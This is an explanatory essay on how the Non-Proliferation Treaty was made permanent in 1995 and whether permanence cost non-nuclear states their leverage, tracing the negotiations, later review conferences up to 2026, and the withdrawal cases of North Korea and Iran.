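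### Why the allies accepted permanence

By 1995, the European allies that had demanded a time limit no longer opposed indefinite extension. Onderco attributes this partly to the United States, which had given its allies conventional military assistance and credible promises of protection, including arrangements to share nuclear weapons within NATO. Several European countries, particularly Germany, had also come to see nuclear weapons as undesirable.

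Shaker reports that Western European states delayed joining the treaty mainly because they feared economic competition and industrial espionage. An inspection agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency and Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, eased these fears and allowed the states to join in time for the first review conference in May 1975.

Twenty years later, France spoke for all 15 members of the European Union, including Germany and Italy, in support of indefinite and unconditional extension. Switzerland took the same position, though it called progress on nuclear disarmament "far from satisfactory".

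The main opposition now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances. Bunn estimated that well over two-thirds of the treaty's parties had no nuclear ally to protect them. He thought the coming vote gave non-nuclear states their first real leverage over the nuclear powers since joining the treaty, and that many would be reluctant to give it up.

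## How was the Non-Proliferation Treaty made permanent in 1995?

On 11 May 1995, at the United Nations in New York, the parties to the NPT decided without a vote that the treaty would stay in force indefinitely. By then 111 of the 178 parties had sponsored a proposal for indefinite extension, 21 more than the required majority. Several governments let the decision pass but told the meeting soon afterwards that they did not support it.

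### The preparatory meetings

A committee of the parties met four times between May 1993 and January 1995 to prepare for the conference. It dealt mostly with procedure, which could affect the outcome. Dhanapala and Rydell recount that many non-aligned governments feared supporters of permanence would force an early vote, before anyone had reviewed the nuclear-weapon states' record on disarmament. In April 1995, the parties agreed that any voting would begin on 10 May, in the last week of the conference. They would vote on all the proposals at once and, if none won a majority, drop the one with the fewest votes and vote again.

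The parties could not agree on whether the vote on extending the treaty should be secret. The non-aligned states wanted a secret ballot to protect governments from pressure, while the Western and Eastern European groups wanted each state to vote openly. Some governments that were ready to support permanence also asked for secrecy. Dhanapala thought these governments wanted to assert their independence, so their request did not prove hidden opposition. On 10 May, the parties finally adopted rules that let the conference choose between a secret and an open vote if it needed one, and UN staff prepared for both.

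Supporters of permanence also worried about attendance. *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020) records a 2018 meeting in Rotterdam where scholars questioned diplomats who had been at the 1995 conference. According to Onderco's introduction, barely half the parties took part in the third preparatory meeting, in September 1994. A decision required a majority of all parties, including absent ones, so a few dissenters could have prevented one if attendance stayed that low.

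### The campaign for votes

The United States led the campaign for indefinite extension, with help from its allies and Russia. Their officials contacted almost every member government. The United States also stopped its nuclear tests, joined negotiations on a comprehensive test ban and dropped its demand for a clause that would have let parties leave the ban after ten years. Dhanapala considers this change in policy crucial, because the 1990 review conference had broken down over the lack of a test ban. He saw no significant concessions on most other questions, such as developing countries' access to nuclear technology, and he calls the campaign a "lowest cost strategy".

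*After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (Rauf and Johnson, 1995) describes how Canada took charge of counting and collecting support. Tariq Rauf had served on the Canadian delegation, and Rebecca Johnson had attended the conference for a group of non-governmental organisations. In early 1995, Canadian officials saw that indefinite extension was the leading option but lacked a majority. They listed 74 governments to lobby in March and April, of which 27 leaned towards indefinite extension, 28 were undecided and 19 leaned against it.

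In late March, a Russian ambassador suggested finding a way to show support publicly. Britain then wrote a one-sentence draft decision, and Canada began collecting sponsors for it on 19 April. A public list was better than private promises because it committed governments openly before anyone knew whether the ballot would be secret.

The list had 65 names on 1 May and 90 on 4 May. Rauf and Johnson explain that several governments that favoured permanence, including Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland, were slow to sign because they feared an early majority would cut short the negotiations on disarmament and stronger reviews.

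Some of the lobbying was heavy-handed. Christopher Westdal, Canada's disarmament ambassador, later acknowledged that powerful countries had applied pressure. According to Onderco, the US government contacted the governments of Mexico and Venezuela, whose diplomats had proposed alternatives, and "effectively muzzled" them. Dhanapala's recollections fit this account. He writes that Venezuela's ambassador left the conference, reportedly because he disagreed with official policy, and that Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico was "unusually subdued". Thomas Graham, a leading member of the American delegation, had blamed Marín Bosch for wrecking the 1990 conference.

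### The split in the Non-Aligned Movement

More than 100 parties belonged to the non-aligned group, so the other parties could not reach 90 votes without some of its members. Graham later wrote that no option could have passed if the group had united against it.

But the non-aligned states wanted different things. Egypt refused to endorse any option without progress towards treaty membership for Israel, which had nuclear facilities outside international inspection. Nigeria wanted a single short extension, and Venezuela wanted 25 years followed by another conference. Indonesia and Iran wanted a rolling extension but had not agreed on the length of each period. Other members had already decided to support permanence.

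Ministers from the Non-Aligned Movement met in Bandung, Indonesia, from 25 to 27 April, during the second week of the New York conference. South Africa and Benin led the support for indefinite extension, and the meeting ended without a common position. Onderco argues that South Africa's insistence kept the movement from opposing indefinite extension. More than half of the treaty's parties were then free to decide individually, which made them easier to lobby.

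Rauf and Johnson think a rolling extension in 25-year periods might have attracted wider support if the Non-Aligned Movement's leaders had proposed it months earlier. Dhanapala, Sri Lanka's ambassador to the United States, personally preferred this option. He thought the movement lacked energetic leadership, but he could not take an active role in it because he was the conference's incoming president.

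### Three draft resolutions

The conference opened on 17 April with 175 parties attending. In the opening debate, 116 of them gave their views, and about 80 backed indefinite extension in some form. By the Acronym Institute's count, only 35 explicitly said it should be unconditional. Dhanapala then consulted the delegations that had not declared a position. He concluded that a majority favoured making the treaty permanent but that many governments also wanted more progress on disarmament.

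The conference had received three proposals by the deadline of 5 May. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) gives the number of states that supported each one.

| Submitted by | Proposal | States behind it on 5 May | States behind it on 11 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Indefinite extension, with recommendations on disarmament and other subjects | 1 | 1 |
| Canada | Indefinite extension, with nothing attached | 103 | 111 |
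| Indonesia | 25-year periods, each beginning automatically unless a majority voted to stop | 11 | 14 |

Only Canada's draft had the 90 co-sponsors needed for a majority. Indonesia's was still 76 short after three more states had joined. Mexico had not sought co-sponsors, so the number it had is a poor guide to how many votes its draft would have won.

Canada's majority was less secure than it looked, because the sponsors of its draft could still change their minds in a ballot. Dhanapala thought many of them found Mexico's draft attractive, and he did not consider the result of a vote certain. If 22 of the 111 sponsors had voted for another draft, Canada's would have had 89 votes and failed in the first round. The treaty would probably still have become permanent, since Mexico's draft also provided for that. But the nuclear-weapon states might then have had to accept Mexico's recommendations,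 including a call to stop producing nuclear weapons.

### South Africa's proposal

On 19 April, South Africa's foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, proposed a compromise between the two sides. South Africa, which had recently given up its nuclear arsenal, had suggested 25-year extensions during the preparatory meetings, each requiring a vote. Nzo now announced that it would support indefinite extension in principle. He also called for stronger reviews of the treaty and a set of principles on non-proliferation and disarmament to serve as a "yardstick" for the parties' conduct.

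Many non-nuclear states feared that they would lose their leverage over the nuclear-weapon states if the treaty became permanent. Dhanapala thought they might accept permanence if they had another way to hold those states to account, so he asked the South Africans to draft one document on principles and another on reviews.

In the second week, Dhanapala began private negotiations with about 25 delegations, including the five nuclear-weapon states, the main critics of permanence and the coordinators of the regional groups. The coordinators reported back to the other delegations, but most governments had no direct part in the drafting. Dhanapala presented his text on extension only once the other two documents were nearly finished, so the critics knew what they would get in return before they had to respond to that text.

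The first document became Decision 1, on reviews. The text adopted by the NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) committed the parties to holding a review conference every five years, without a majority having to request each one. A preparatory committee would normally meet for ten working days in each of the three years before a review conference, with a fourth meeting if necessary. (Rauf and Johnson give four annual meetings, but the fourth is optional.) Earlier committees had mainly arranged procedure, but the new ones would also discuss how to carry out the treaty and make recommendations to the review conference. The conferences would have to assess past performance and identify further steps.

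The second document, on principles and objectives, became Decision 2. It has 20 numbered paragraphs, on subjects ranging from inspections to nuclear energy. The most contested part dealt with disarmament and contained three commitments:

- to complete negotiations on a comprehensive test ban by the end of 1996, with the nuclear-weapon states exercising "utmost restraint" until the ban took effect;
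- to begin negotiations immediately on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, meaning the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs, and to conclude them early;
- for the nuclear-weapon states to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their weapons, with the ultimate goal of eliminating them.

Only the test ban had a deadline. The Acronym Institute's report describes how the nuclear-weapon states resisted a wider timetable. Mexico had wanted them to stop testing until the ban took effect, but France and China got this weakened to "utmost restraint", which left room for further tests. The parties did not settle whether the fissile material ban would cover existing stocks. The Western nuclear powers also tried to keep out the phrase about eliminating nuclear weapons, but failed. The phrase was easier for them to accept because it included the word "ultimate", which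 they could read as referring to a distant future.

Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, wanted clearer links between the documents. Dhanapala therefore referred to Decisions 1 and 2 in the preamble of Decision 3, which extended the treaty. Indonesia also had specific objectives added to South Africa's principles, to give later conferences something more concrete to measure.

### The Middle East resolution

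The three decisions were almost ready on 9 May when 14 Arab states submitted a resolution that expressed concern about Israel's nuclear facilities and called on Israel to join the treaty. The Arab governments objected to permanently renouncing nuclear weapons while Israel had made no such promise. According to Onderco, Egypt threatened to call a vote on extension if the conference did not deal with the matter.

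The United States refused to let the resolution single out Israel, arguing that this could damage the Middle East peace process. The negotiators also could not agree on naming all the states in the region that were outside the treaty, a group that then included Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. Egypt's ambassador appealed to Dhanapala, who postponed the extension decision for another day. President Clinton took part in the discussions from Moscow.

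The final resolution named no country. It called on all Middle Eastern states that had not joined the treaty to do so, "without exception", and to accept international inspection of their nuclear facilities. It also called for practical steps towards making the region a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Arab states would not sponsor this weaker text, so Dhanapala asked the United States, Britain and Russia to sponsor it. Those three governments are the treaty's depositaries, which keep its official documents, and their sponsorship gave the resolution more weight.

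Onderco believes that the treaty would have been extended indefinitely even without the resolution. Dhanapala doubts that a vote could have been avoided in that case. Both can be right, since supporters of indefinite extension already had a majority but needed the Arab states' cooperation to avoid a vote.

### How Dhanapala avoided a vote

An early draft of Decision 3 declared "by consensus" that a majority of the parties wanted indefinite extension. Some governments objected because, although they were willing to acknowledge that the majority existed, they did not want to appear to belong to it. Dhanapala removed the words "by consensus". The final text records that "a majority exists" for indefinite extension and that the treaty will therefore continue indefinitely.

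The meeting on 11 May began two hours late because Iran objected to the Middle East resolution's endorsement of the peace process. The sponsors of the Mexican, Canadian and Indonesian drafts had agreed not to press their proposals. Dhanapala told the delegates that a majority clearly existed and that he saw no need for a vote. He asked whether anyone objected to the three decisions. Nobody did, and he declared them adopted. The conference then adopted the Middle East resolution, also without a vote, after making a small change to meet Iran's objection.

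Supporters of permanence had good reasons to accept this procedure even though they had enough votes. Many feared that a narrow or bitter vote would weaken the treaty's authority. They also could not be sure how a ballot would go, because Mexico's draft was still available and the dispute over secrecy was unresolved. The critics expected to lose a vote. By avoiding one, they could keep the commitments in Decisions 1 and 2 and tell their own publics that they had not endorsed indefinite extension.

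Several governments that had not objected when Dhanapala asked expressed reservations immediately afterwards, according to the United Nations record. Malaysia said the decision did not have consensus and that a secret ballot would have produced a different outcome. Nigeria said it could not support indefinite extension but would not stand in the majority's way. Egypt said it favoured a limited extension because the treaty did not yet include every state. Syria said it could not agree to extension unless Israel joined.

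Malaysia's claim about a secret ballot cannot be tested. Canada's draft could have failed if about a fifth of its sponsors had stopped supporting it, but Indonesia's proposal for a rolling extension would have needed far more defections to pass.

### Legal and political commitments

On the day of the decision, Graham told reporters that the extension was legally binding and that the decisions on reviews and principles were politically binding. This matched his earlier view that Article X.2 allowed the conference to decide only the treaty's duration. A state that ignored Decision 2 would break a public promise but not the treaty. The Middle East resolution was also a political commitment.

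Other governments stressed the link between the three decisions. Indonesia said all three were equally important, and Iran went further, calling the result a "conditional indefinite extension". Iran's reading has little legal support in the text, because the sentence that extends the treaty contains no condition and the references to Decisions 1 and 2 appear only in the preamble. Rauf and Johnson note that failing to keep the political promises would not cancel the treaty's permanence. They also suggest that political commitments can become as binding under customary international law as treaty obligations. But states would have to treat them as law in practice, and the nuclear-weapon states had carefully avoided any appearance of conditions in the negotiations.

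Still, Rauf and Johnson estimate that the promises persuaded perhaps a third of the parties to accept indefinite extension without a vote.

### No declaration on the review

The conference also had to review how the parties had carried out the treaty over the previous five years. It ended on 12 May without agreeing on a declaration about that review. The committees on inspections and on nuclear energy had settled most of their texts, but the committee on disarmament had produced a 32-page draft full of disputed passages. One paragraph, on stationing nuclear weapons abroad, had eight versions.

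Dhanapala mainly blames a lack of time and the delegates' preoccupation with extension. Many senior diplomats had spent the conference in his private negotiations and turned their full attention to the review only in the last day and a half. But both sides rejected a proposal to reuse the disarmament language from Decision 2, which they had accepted the day before. This suggests that time was not the only obstacle. Rauf and Johnson report that Britain and France, among others, were satisfied with the extension and reluctant to compromise further, while some non-aligned governments felt they had already been pushed too far.

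The non-aligned states were much more united on disarmament than they had been on extension, but the Western group was divided. Sweden and Ireland wanted a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons, and after the extension decision Canada, Australia and Japan joined those pressing the nuclear-weapon states to compromise.

### Why did indefinite extension win?

Many critics attributed the decision to American pressure. Iran said that the nuclear powers and their allies had sought support "by any means possible", and Malaysia complained that they had used their numbers to intimidate others. Westdal's admission and the treatment of Mexico and Venezuela show that these complaints had some basis. Pressure probably also improved attendance, which mattered because of the majority required.

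But pressure alone is unlikely to explain the 111 sponsors. Rauf and Johnson believe most states decided for themselves that the treaty served their security, and that the nuclear powers underestimated this support. They add that repeated diplomatic approaches annoyed governments that had already decided in favour. Rauf had worked for the delegation that collected the signatures, so he had some reason to describe them as freely given. Still, several governments that favoured permanence resisted signing Canada's list until late in the negotiations, which suggests they were not simply following instructions from Washington.

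In *Networked Nonproliferation*, Onderco argues that even the United States could not have succeeded by coercion or persuasion alone. He attributes its success to its central position in networks of governments and diplomats, which let it work with others who had influence where it had less. The campaign provides evidence of such networks. Canada worked through an informal group of 39 mostly Western and Eastern European states, and a smaller group of seven, including the United States, met six times to manage the list of sponsors. Canada also brought together supporters from Africa, Asia and Latin America so that permanence would not look like a purely Western cause.

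The Programme for Promoting Nuclear Non-Proliferation, a private body, had also brought diplomats and experts together at seminars for years. Dhanapala belonged to its core group and says he learned a great deal there. Its chairman, Ben Sanders, advised him at the conference and, according to Onderco, drafted many of the compromise texts. These contacts help explain how the negotiators found acceptable wording so quickly. It is harder to show that they changed governments' positions, because people who attended seminars on preserving the treaty probably valued it already.

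South Africa's contribution is easier to trace. According to Onderco, Western governments had spent the months before the conference counting votes and had prepared no package to offer their opponents. Nzo proposed one in his speech. The participants in Rotterdam also discussed earlier exchanges between governments about the principles, so the idea may predate April. But South Africa proposed it publicly, wrote the first drafts and helped prevent a common non-aligned position at Bandung.

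Onderco thinks indefinite extension was unlikely to succeed before South Africa intervened, but Rauf and Johnson write that a majority for it was already clear in the first week. Canada's list reached 90 names two weeks after Nzo's speech, but some supporters had deliberately delayed signing, so the dates do not settle the question. If Rauf and Johnson are right, South Africa's compromise did more to avoid a vote than to create the majority.

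The treaty had broad support, even among critics of making it permanent. A non-nuclear state benefits if its neighbours also remain non-nuclear, and none of the three drafts would have let the treaty lapse in 1995. Malaysia told the conference that a rolling extension would "in effect" have been indefinite, while giving the parties a legal basis to keep reviewing the nuclear powers' performance. Malaysia and Nigeria both reaffirmed their commitment to the treaty after losing the argument.

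This support explains why the treaty survived, but not why it became permanent instead of continuing in 25-year periods. According to the Acronym Institute, observers before the conference thought a rolling extension by consensus was about as likely as an indefinite extension by majority vote. Supporters of permanence had a single proposal and had been organising for two years. Their opponents agreed on 25-year periods only at Bandung, after the conference had begun.

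## Did permanence cost the non-nuclear states their leverage?

Critics of the 1995 decision argue that the non-nuclear states gave up their only means of making the nuclear-weapon states disarm. Until then, the nuclear powers needed the votes of a majority of the parties, nearly all of them non-nuclear, to secure the treaty's future, and afterwards they needed none. Even du Preez (2026), a diplomat who helped bring about the extension, accepts in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* that permanence "eroded the leverage" in Article X, though he doubts that a renewal vote would have served the parties better.

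The timing of the nuclear powers' concessions supports the critics. ACRONYM's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000) lists what they offered shortly before the conference opened. In the test-ban talks, they dropped several unpopular demands, including an exception for safety tests. Each issued a declaration on not using nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, and the UN Security Council noted these declarations in a resolution on 11 April 1995, six days before the opening. They also announced further weapons withdrawals.

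The nuclear-weapon states' attitude changed once the treaty was permanent. ACRONYM found that at the preparatory meetings of 1997 to 1999 they "seemed to regret having agreed to so much in 1995" and resisted any new procedure that others might use to press them on disarmament.

But the nuclear states also faced pressures other than the vote. In 1992, for example, the US Congress passed a law to end American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. The United States therefore already had domestic reasons to adopt some of what it offered in 1995.

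### What became of the 1995 promises

| Promise in 1995 | What followed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A comprehensive test ban by the end of 1996 | Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 | Not in force; nine required ratifications missing |
| Early conclusion of a ban on producing fissile material for weapons | No sustained negotiations | No treaty |
| Steps towards a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, with every state in the region in the NPT | Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates joined by 1997 | No zone; Israel still outside the NPT |
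| "Systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons | World total fell from roughly 40,000 warheads to about 12,000 | No agreed limits on US and Russian forces |
| Stronger reviews | Preparatory meetings began to discuss substance | Three review conferences in a row without an agreed outcome |

Negotiators met the 1996 deadline for the test ban, but the promise of "utmost restraint" in the meantime had less effect. China tested a weapon on 15 May 1995, four days after the extension decision, and France resumed testing that September. According to the Acronym Institute, China's stock reply to complaints from other governments was that it was exercising utmost restraint. One non-aligned delegate said afterwards, "We should have held out for the moratorium language."

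France stopped testing in January 1996 and China in July. None of the five nuclear-weapon states has announced a test explosion since, although the United States accuses China of having conducted one in 2020. The test ban treaty can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, counts nine that have not, including the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

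The ban on producing fissile material was to be negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that works by consensus. Its members have agreed on a mandate more than once but have never sustained negotiations. Pakistan has been the main objector for much of the time since 2009. It wants a treaty to cover existing stocks because India's are larger. Separately, the United States, Russia, Britain and France have declared that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons, but China has not.

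Pakistan and Israel are not parties to the NPT, and bringing Israel in was the main aim of the Middle East resolution. A vote on the NPT's future could have put pressure on them only indirectly, through their allies. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are also among the nine states keeping the test ban from entering into force. So the unkept promises are an unreliable measure of what the nuclear-weapon states might have done under threat of a vote.

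Arsenals are a better test, because the five nuclear-weapon states control them directly. Independent estimates, which are rough for the Soviet Union and Russia, put the world total at about 38,000 warheads in 1970, 70,000 in 1986, 40,000 in 1995 and 12,000 in 2025. The total nearly doubled in the treaty's first 16 years, when the parties had yet to vote on its future. It fell by more than 40 per cent between 1986 and 1995, and by about 70 per cent in the 30 years after the treaty became permanent.

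According to declassified figures, the US stockpile fell from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 10,904 in 1995. It barely changed until 2002, when it was 10,457, then fell to 5,709 by 2007 and 3,748 by 2023. The cuts before 1995 came as the Cold War ended. George W. Bush's administration ordered most of the cuts after 2002, while paying little attention to the disarmament commitments of earlier review conferences.

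These figures do not fit the idea that a pending vote drove disarmament. But much of what the two countries scrapped was surplus from the Cold War, and the decline has not led to abolition. China's arsenal has grown from a few hundred warheads to about 600. Kimball points out that the United States and Russia have no agreed limits on their forces for the first time since 1972, and that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating reductions.

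### The review conferences from 2000 to 2022

After the renewal vote was gone, non-nuclear states were supposed to use review conferences to hold the nuclear powers to account. The first one after 1995 went well. Du Preez describes how South Africa and other middle powers, including Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, formed the New Agenda Coalition in 1998 to push for disarmament. In 2000 they negotiated privately with the nuclear-weapon states, with a Norwegian diplomat as moderator. The talks produced 13 "practical steps", including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals.

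This was a firmer commitment than the "ultimate goal" of 1995, and the coalition obtained it without a vote it could use as a threat. Du Preez partly credits the leaders of the American delegation, who were willing to look for achievable goals, and partly the Non-Aligned Movement's broad support. It also helped that, in the weeks before the conference, Russia's parliament had approved both the test ban and START II, a treaty on further cuts to long-range forces.

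The agreement did not last. One of the 13 steps called for preserving the ABM Treaty, which the United States left two years later. At the 2005 conference, the Bush administration would not treat the 2000 commitments as the starting point, while Egypt and others insisted on them. The parties did not adopt an agenda until the second week, and the conference ended without agreement on substance.

In 2010 they agreed again, this time on a 64-point action plan and a conference in 2012 on the Middle East zone. The United States and Russia had signed New START a month earlier. The Middle East conference was never held, and the dispute over it caused the next review to fail in 2015. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States blocked agreement at that review over a new proposal for such a conference. At the following review, which the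 pandemic delayed by two years to 2022, Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

Two of the six review conferences since 1995 have reached agreement. The record before permanence was much the same, with the parties agreeing on a final declaration at two of five conferences (1975 and 1985, but not 1980, 1990 or 1995). These are too few conferences to reveal a small effect of permanence. But the prospect of an extension vote clearly did not make the nuclear powers easy to deal with, since the 1990 conference, the last before the vote, broke down over the test ban.

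### What blocked agreement in 2026

The eleventh review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026, after four weeks, with no agreed document. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put his final draft forward because he saw that it lacked consensus.

The main obstacle was a paragraph stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the paragraph and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. In the closing meeting, the American representative accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage. Kimball puts more of the blame on the United States, for demanding the paragraph and for keeping out any criticism of the attacks.

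Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the parties deadlocked over a single regional issue, as they had in 2015 and 2022. But Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that settling the Iran dispute would have been enough to end the deadlock. South Korea was unhappy that a passage on North Korea's weapons had been removed at Russia's urging, and the parties still disagreed about Zaporizhzhia.

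None of these disputes was about the treaty's duration. The wars in Iran and Ukraine would have divided the parties whether the treaty was permanent or on its second 25-year term.

The draft is better evidence for the critics. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The final version asked them only for "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control talks. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records other passages that were in the first draft but not the last, including support for a successor to New START, a reference to no first use, and the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons.

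The five nuclear-weapon states faced no obvious consequences for this. Governments that objected could complain, as the New Agenda Coalition did, but they had nothing to withhold. They kept wording in support of the test ban, over American opposition, but that success may matter little because the draft was never adopted. In 1995 a committee agreed to reject so-called peaceful nuclear explosions, and China ignored this in the test-ban talks because that year's conference had never adopted a final declaration.

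The parties also failed to improve the review process. The draft would have set aside time at the next review conference, due in 2031, to question the nuclear-weapon states about their national reports. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on reviews as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China objected to adopting part of the package without the rest. According to Chatham House, Iran also blocked the proposal.

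Permanence limited the damage in one respect. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told reporters after the meeting that all legal obligations under the treaty remained in force. She also warned the five nuclear-weapon states not to assume that others would go on keeping their promises if the five ignored their own.

### Would a renewal vote have worked better?

The usual reply to the critics is that carrying out a threat to end the treaty would have hurt the non-nuclear states, which rely on it to keep their neighbours non-nuclear. Chatham House notes that far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. Suppose the treaty is worth 10 to a non-nuclear state and real progress on disarmament would add 3. If the nuclear powers offer nothing, the state can vote to continue the treaty and keep its 10, or help end it and get 0. The nuclear powers know it will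 vote to continue.

The behaviour of the non-nuclear states supports this. In 1999, after a failed preparatory meeting the year before, the governments most frustrated with the nuclear powers still allowed the necessary procedural decisions to pass. ACRONYM explains that they did not want to harm a treaty on which their own security depended.

But a vote can create pressure even when nobody wants the treaty to end, because it might fail through absences, quarrels or miscalculation. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of failure if the nuclear powers offer nothing, and none if they make the concession worth 3. Without a vote, the treaty is worth 10 to the non-nuclear state. With a vote, it is worth 13 if the nuclear powers make the concession and 9 on average if they don't. The state is better off with the vote if it thinks the chance of a concession is above one in four.

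In this example, the leverage comes entirely from the risk of losing the treaty, because the nuclear powers would have no reason to offer anything if the vote could not fail. Governments that wanted to keep the vote were therefore accepting some of that risk, whether or not they said so.

Du Preez thinks that extending the treaty by 25-year periods in 1995 would have put it in considerable danger. The parties would have had to decide on a further period at the 2022 conference, which went so badly that he suspects renewal might have been impossible.

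The failed conference is weaker evidence for this than it seems. States at review conferences seek consensus, so one determined government can prevent an outcome. An extension under Article X needed only a majority, so neither Russia in 2022 nor Iran in 2026 could have vetoed one. Attendance might have been a bigger problem. A majority of the treaty's 191 parties is 96. Only 130 states took part in the 2026 conference, and at that attendance almost three-quarters of those present would have had to vote in favour.

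The non-nuclear states' leverage would also have depended on which kind of renewal the parties chose. A green-light extension, which Du Preez's own delegation had studied, could have lapsed in a bad year. Under Indonesia's red-light draft, the treaty would almost certainly have survived 2022, since 96 governments would have had to vote to stop it. But the nuclear powers would have known that, so the vote would have given the non-nuclear states little leverage.

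The critics have a stronger argument if they start from the fact that the nuclear powers wanted permanence in 1995, rather than another fixed period, as well as the treaty's survival. The nuclear powers were willing to make promises to get it. Non-nuclear states could have withheld permanence without risking the treaty by choosing long periods that renewed automatically, then offered it again in 2020 in return for larger concessions. By accepting permanence in 1995, they gave up that leverage in exchange for promises that were not legally binding and mostly had no deadlines.

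It is uncertain how much more the non-nuclear states could have obtained. Supporters of permanence already had a majority on paper, and the nuclear powers might have stopped caring about the difference once a 25-year extension had passed. France and China gave up very little even on the test ban, where the pressure was greatest.

### Evidence that could separate the two views

If the nuclear powers made concessions to win the vote, their internal papers from 1993 to 1995 should show officials recommending steps they would otherwise have opposed. Some of the diplomatic record supports this explanation. In February 1995, President Clinton wrote to Nelson Mandela asking for South Africa's support for indefinite extension. According to du Preez, who handled the letter in Pretoria, it placed the request in the context of the test ban, talks on fissile material and further cuts in American and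 Russian stockpiles. The letter shows that Washington expected these policies to win votes, but not that it adopted them for that reason.

Comparing the NPT with other treaties could also help. If renewal votes give leverage, we would expect reluctant parties to make concessions shortly before each vote and stall afterwards. The NPT had only one such vote, and it coincided with the end of the Cold War, which would have reduced arsenals anyway.

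Warhead numbers rose and fell with relations between Washington and Moscow and with decisions inside each government, and a vote on the NPT would probably have made little difference to them. But the vote seems to have affected what the nuclear powers were willing to promise, and when, with the test ban's deadline as the best example. The agreement in 2000 shows that non-nuclear states could still win promises after they had given up the vote, at least when the United States was willing to bargain.

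### The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

Many non-nuclear states have since tried another approach. In July 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession as well as use. It entered into force in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined.

The new treaty exerts pressure quite differently from a renewal vote. Its supporters hope to make nuclear weapons disreputable, so that governments, banks and voters in nuclear-armed countries view them as they view chemical weapons. The supporters do not threaten to take away anything the nuclear powers value, because their own promises not to acquire nuclear weapons stay in place. They therefore avoid making a threat that would hurt themselves, but the nuclear powers also lose little by not joining. The five have never accepted that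 the treaty creates any obligations for them.

The prohibition treaty may have had some effect on the NPT debate. The final draft in 2026 still mentioned it after many stronger passages on disarmament had been removed. But that draft was weaker than what the nuclear powers had accepted in 2000 and 2010, before the prohibition treaty existed.

The negotiators gave the new treaty unlimited duration rather than trying to recreate the leverage of a fixed term. Its withdrawal clause is also stricter than the NPT's. A party must give twelve months' notice instead of three, and if it is in an armed conflict when the notice period ends, it stays bound until the conflict is over.

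### North Korea's two notices

The indefinite extension ended the parties' collective choice over the treaty's future, but each state kept its right to withdraw under Article X.1. North Korea is the only state to have used that right, and it gave notice both before and after 1995.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. On 12 March 1993, after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) demanded access to two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste, North Korea announced that it would withdraw. It cited the demand and a joint American and South Korean military exercise as threats to its supreme interests. The Security Council called on it to reconsider. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

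On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it was ending the suspension of its withdrawal from the NPT and that the withdrawal would take effect the next day. By its count, 89 days of the notice period had passed in 1993 and only one remained.

Article X does not mention suspending a withdrawal notice. If North Korea had in effect cancelled its notice in 1993, it had to give a new three-month notice in 2003 and could not have left before April. Some governments and lawyers also question whether its stated reasons met the clause's requirements, or whether a state can escape the consequences of violating a treaty by leaving it. But the clause lets the departing state judge its own reasons, and even if a new notice was required, the three months ended long ago.

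The parties to the NPT have never settled whether North Korea is still a member. Successive conference chairs have avoided ruling on it, and the United Nations' figure of 191 parties includes North Korea. After the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Security Council demanded that it retract its announcement of withdrawal, but it has not done so.

The long dispute has had little effect on North Korea's weapons programme, but it has kept other governments from having to accept that a state can violate the treaty, leave it and be free of its obligations. The treaty's duration made no difference, because North Korea could use the same withdrawal clause, with the same three months' notice, in 1993, when the treaty had two years of its fixed term left, and in 2003, when it had no end date.

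### Iran's threats to leave

Iran has raised the prospect of withdrawal repeatedly since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025, and more insistently since they attacked again in February 2026.

On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, for breaching its non-proliferation obligations. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency estimates that before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors have not been able to establish how much is left.

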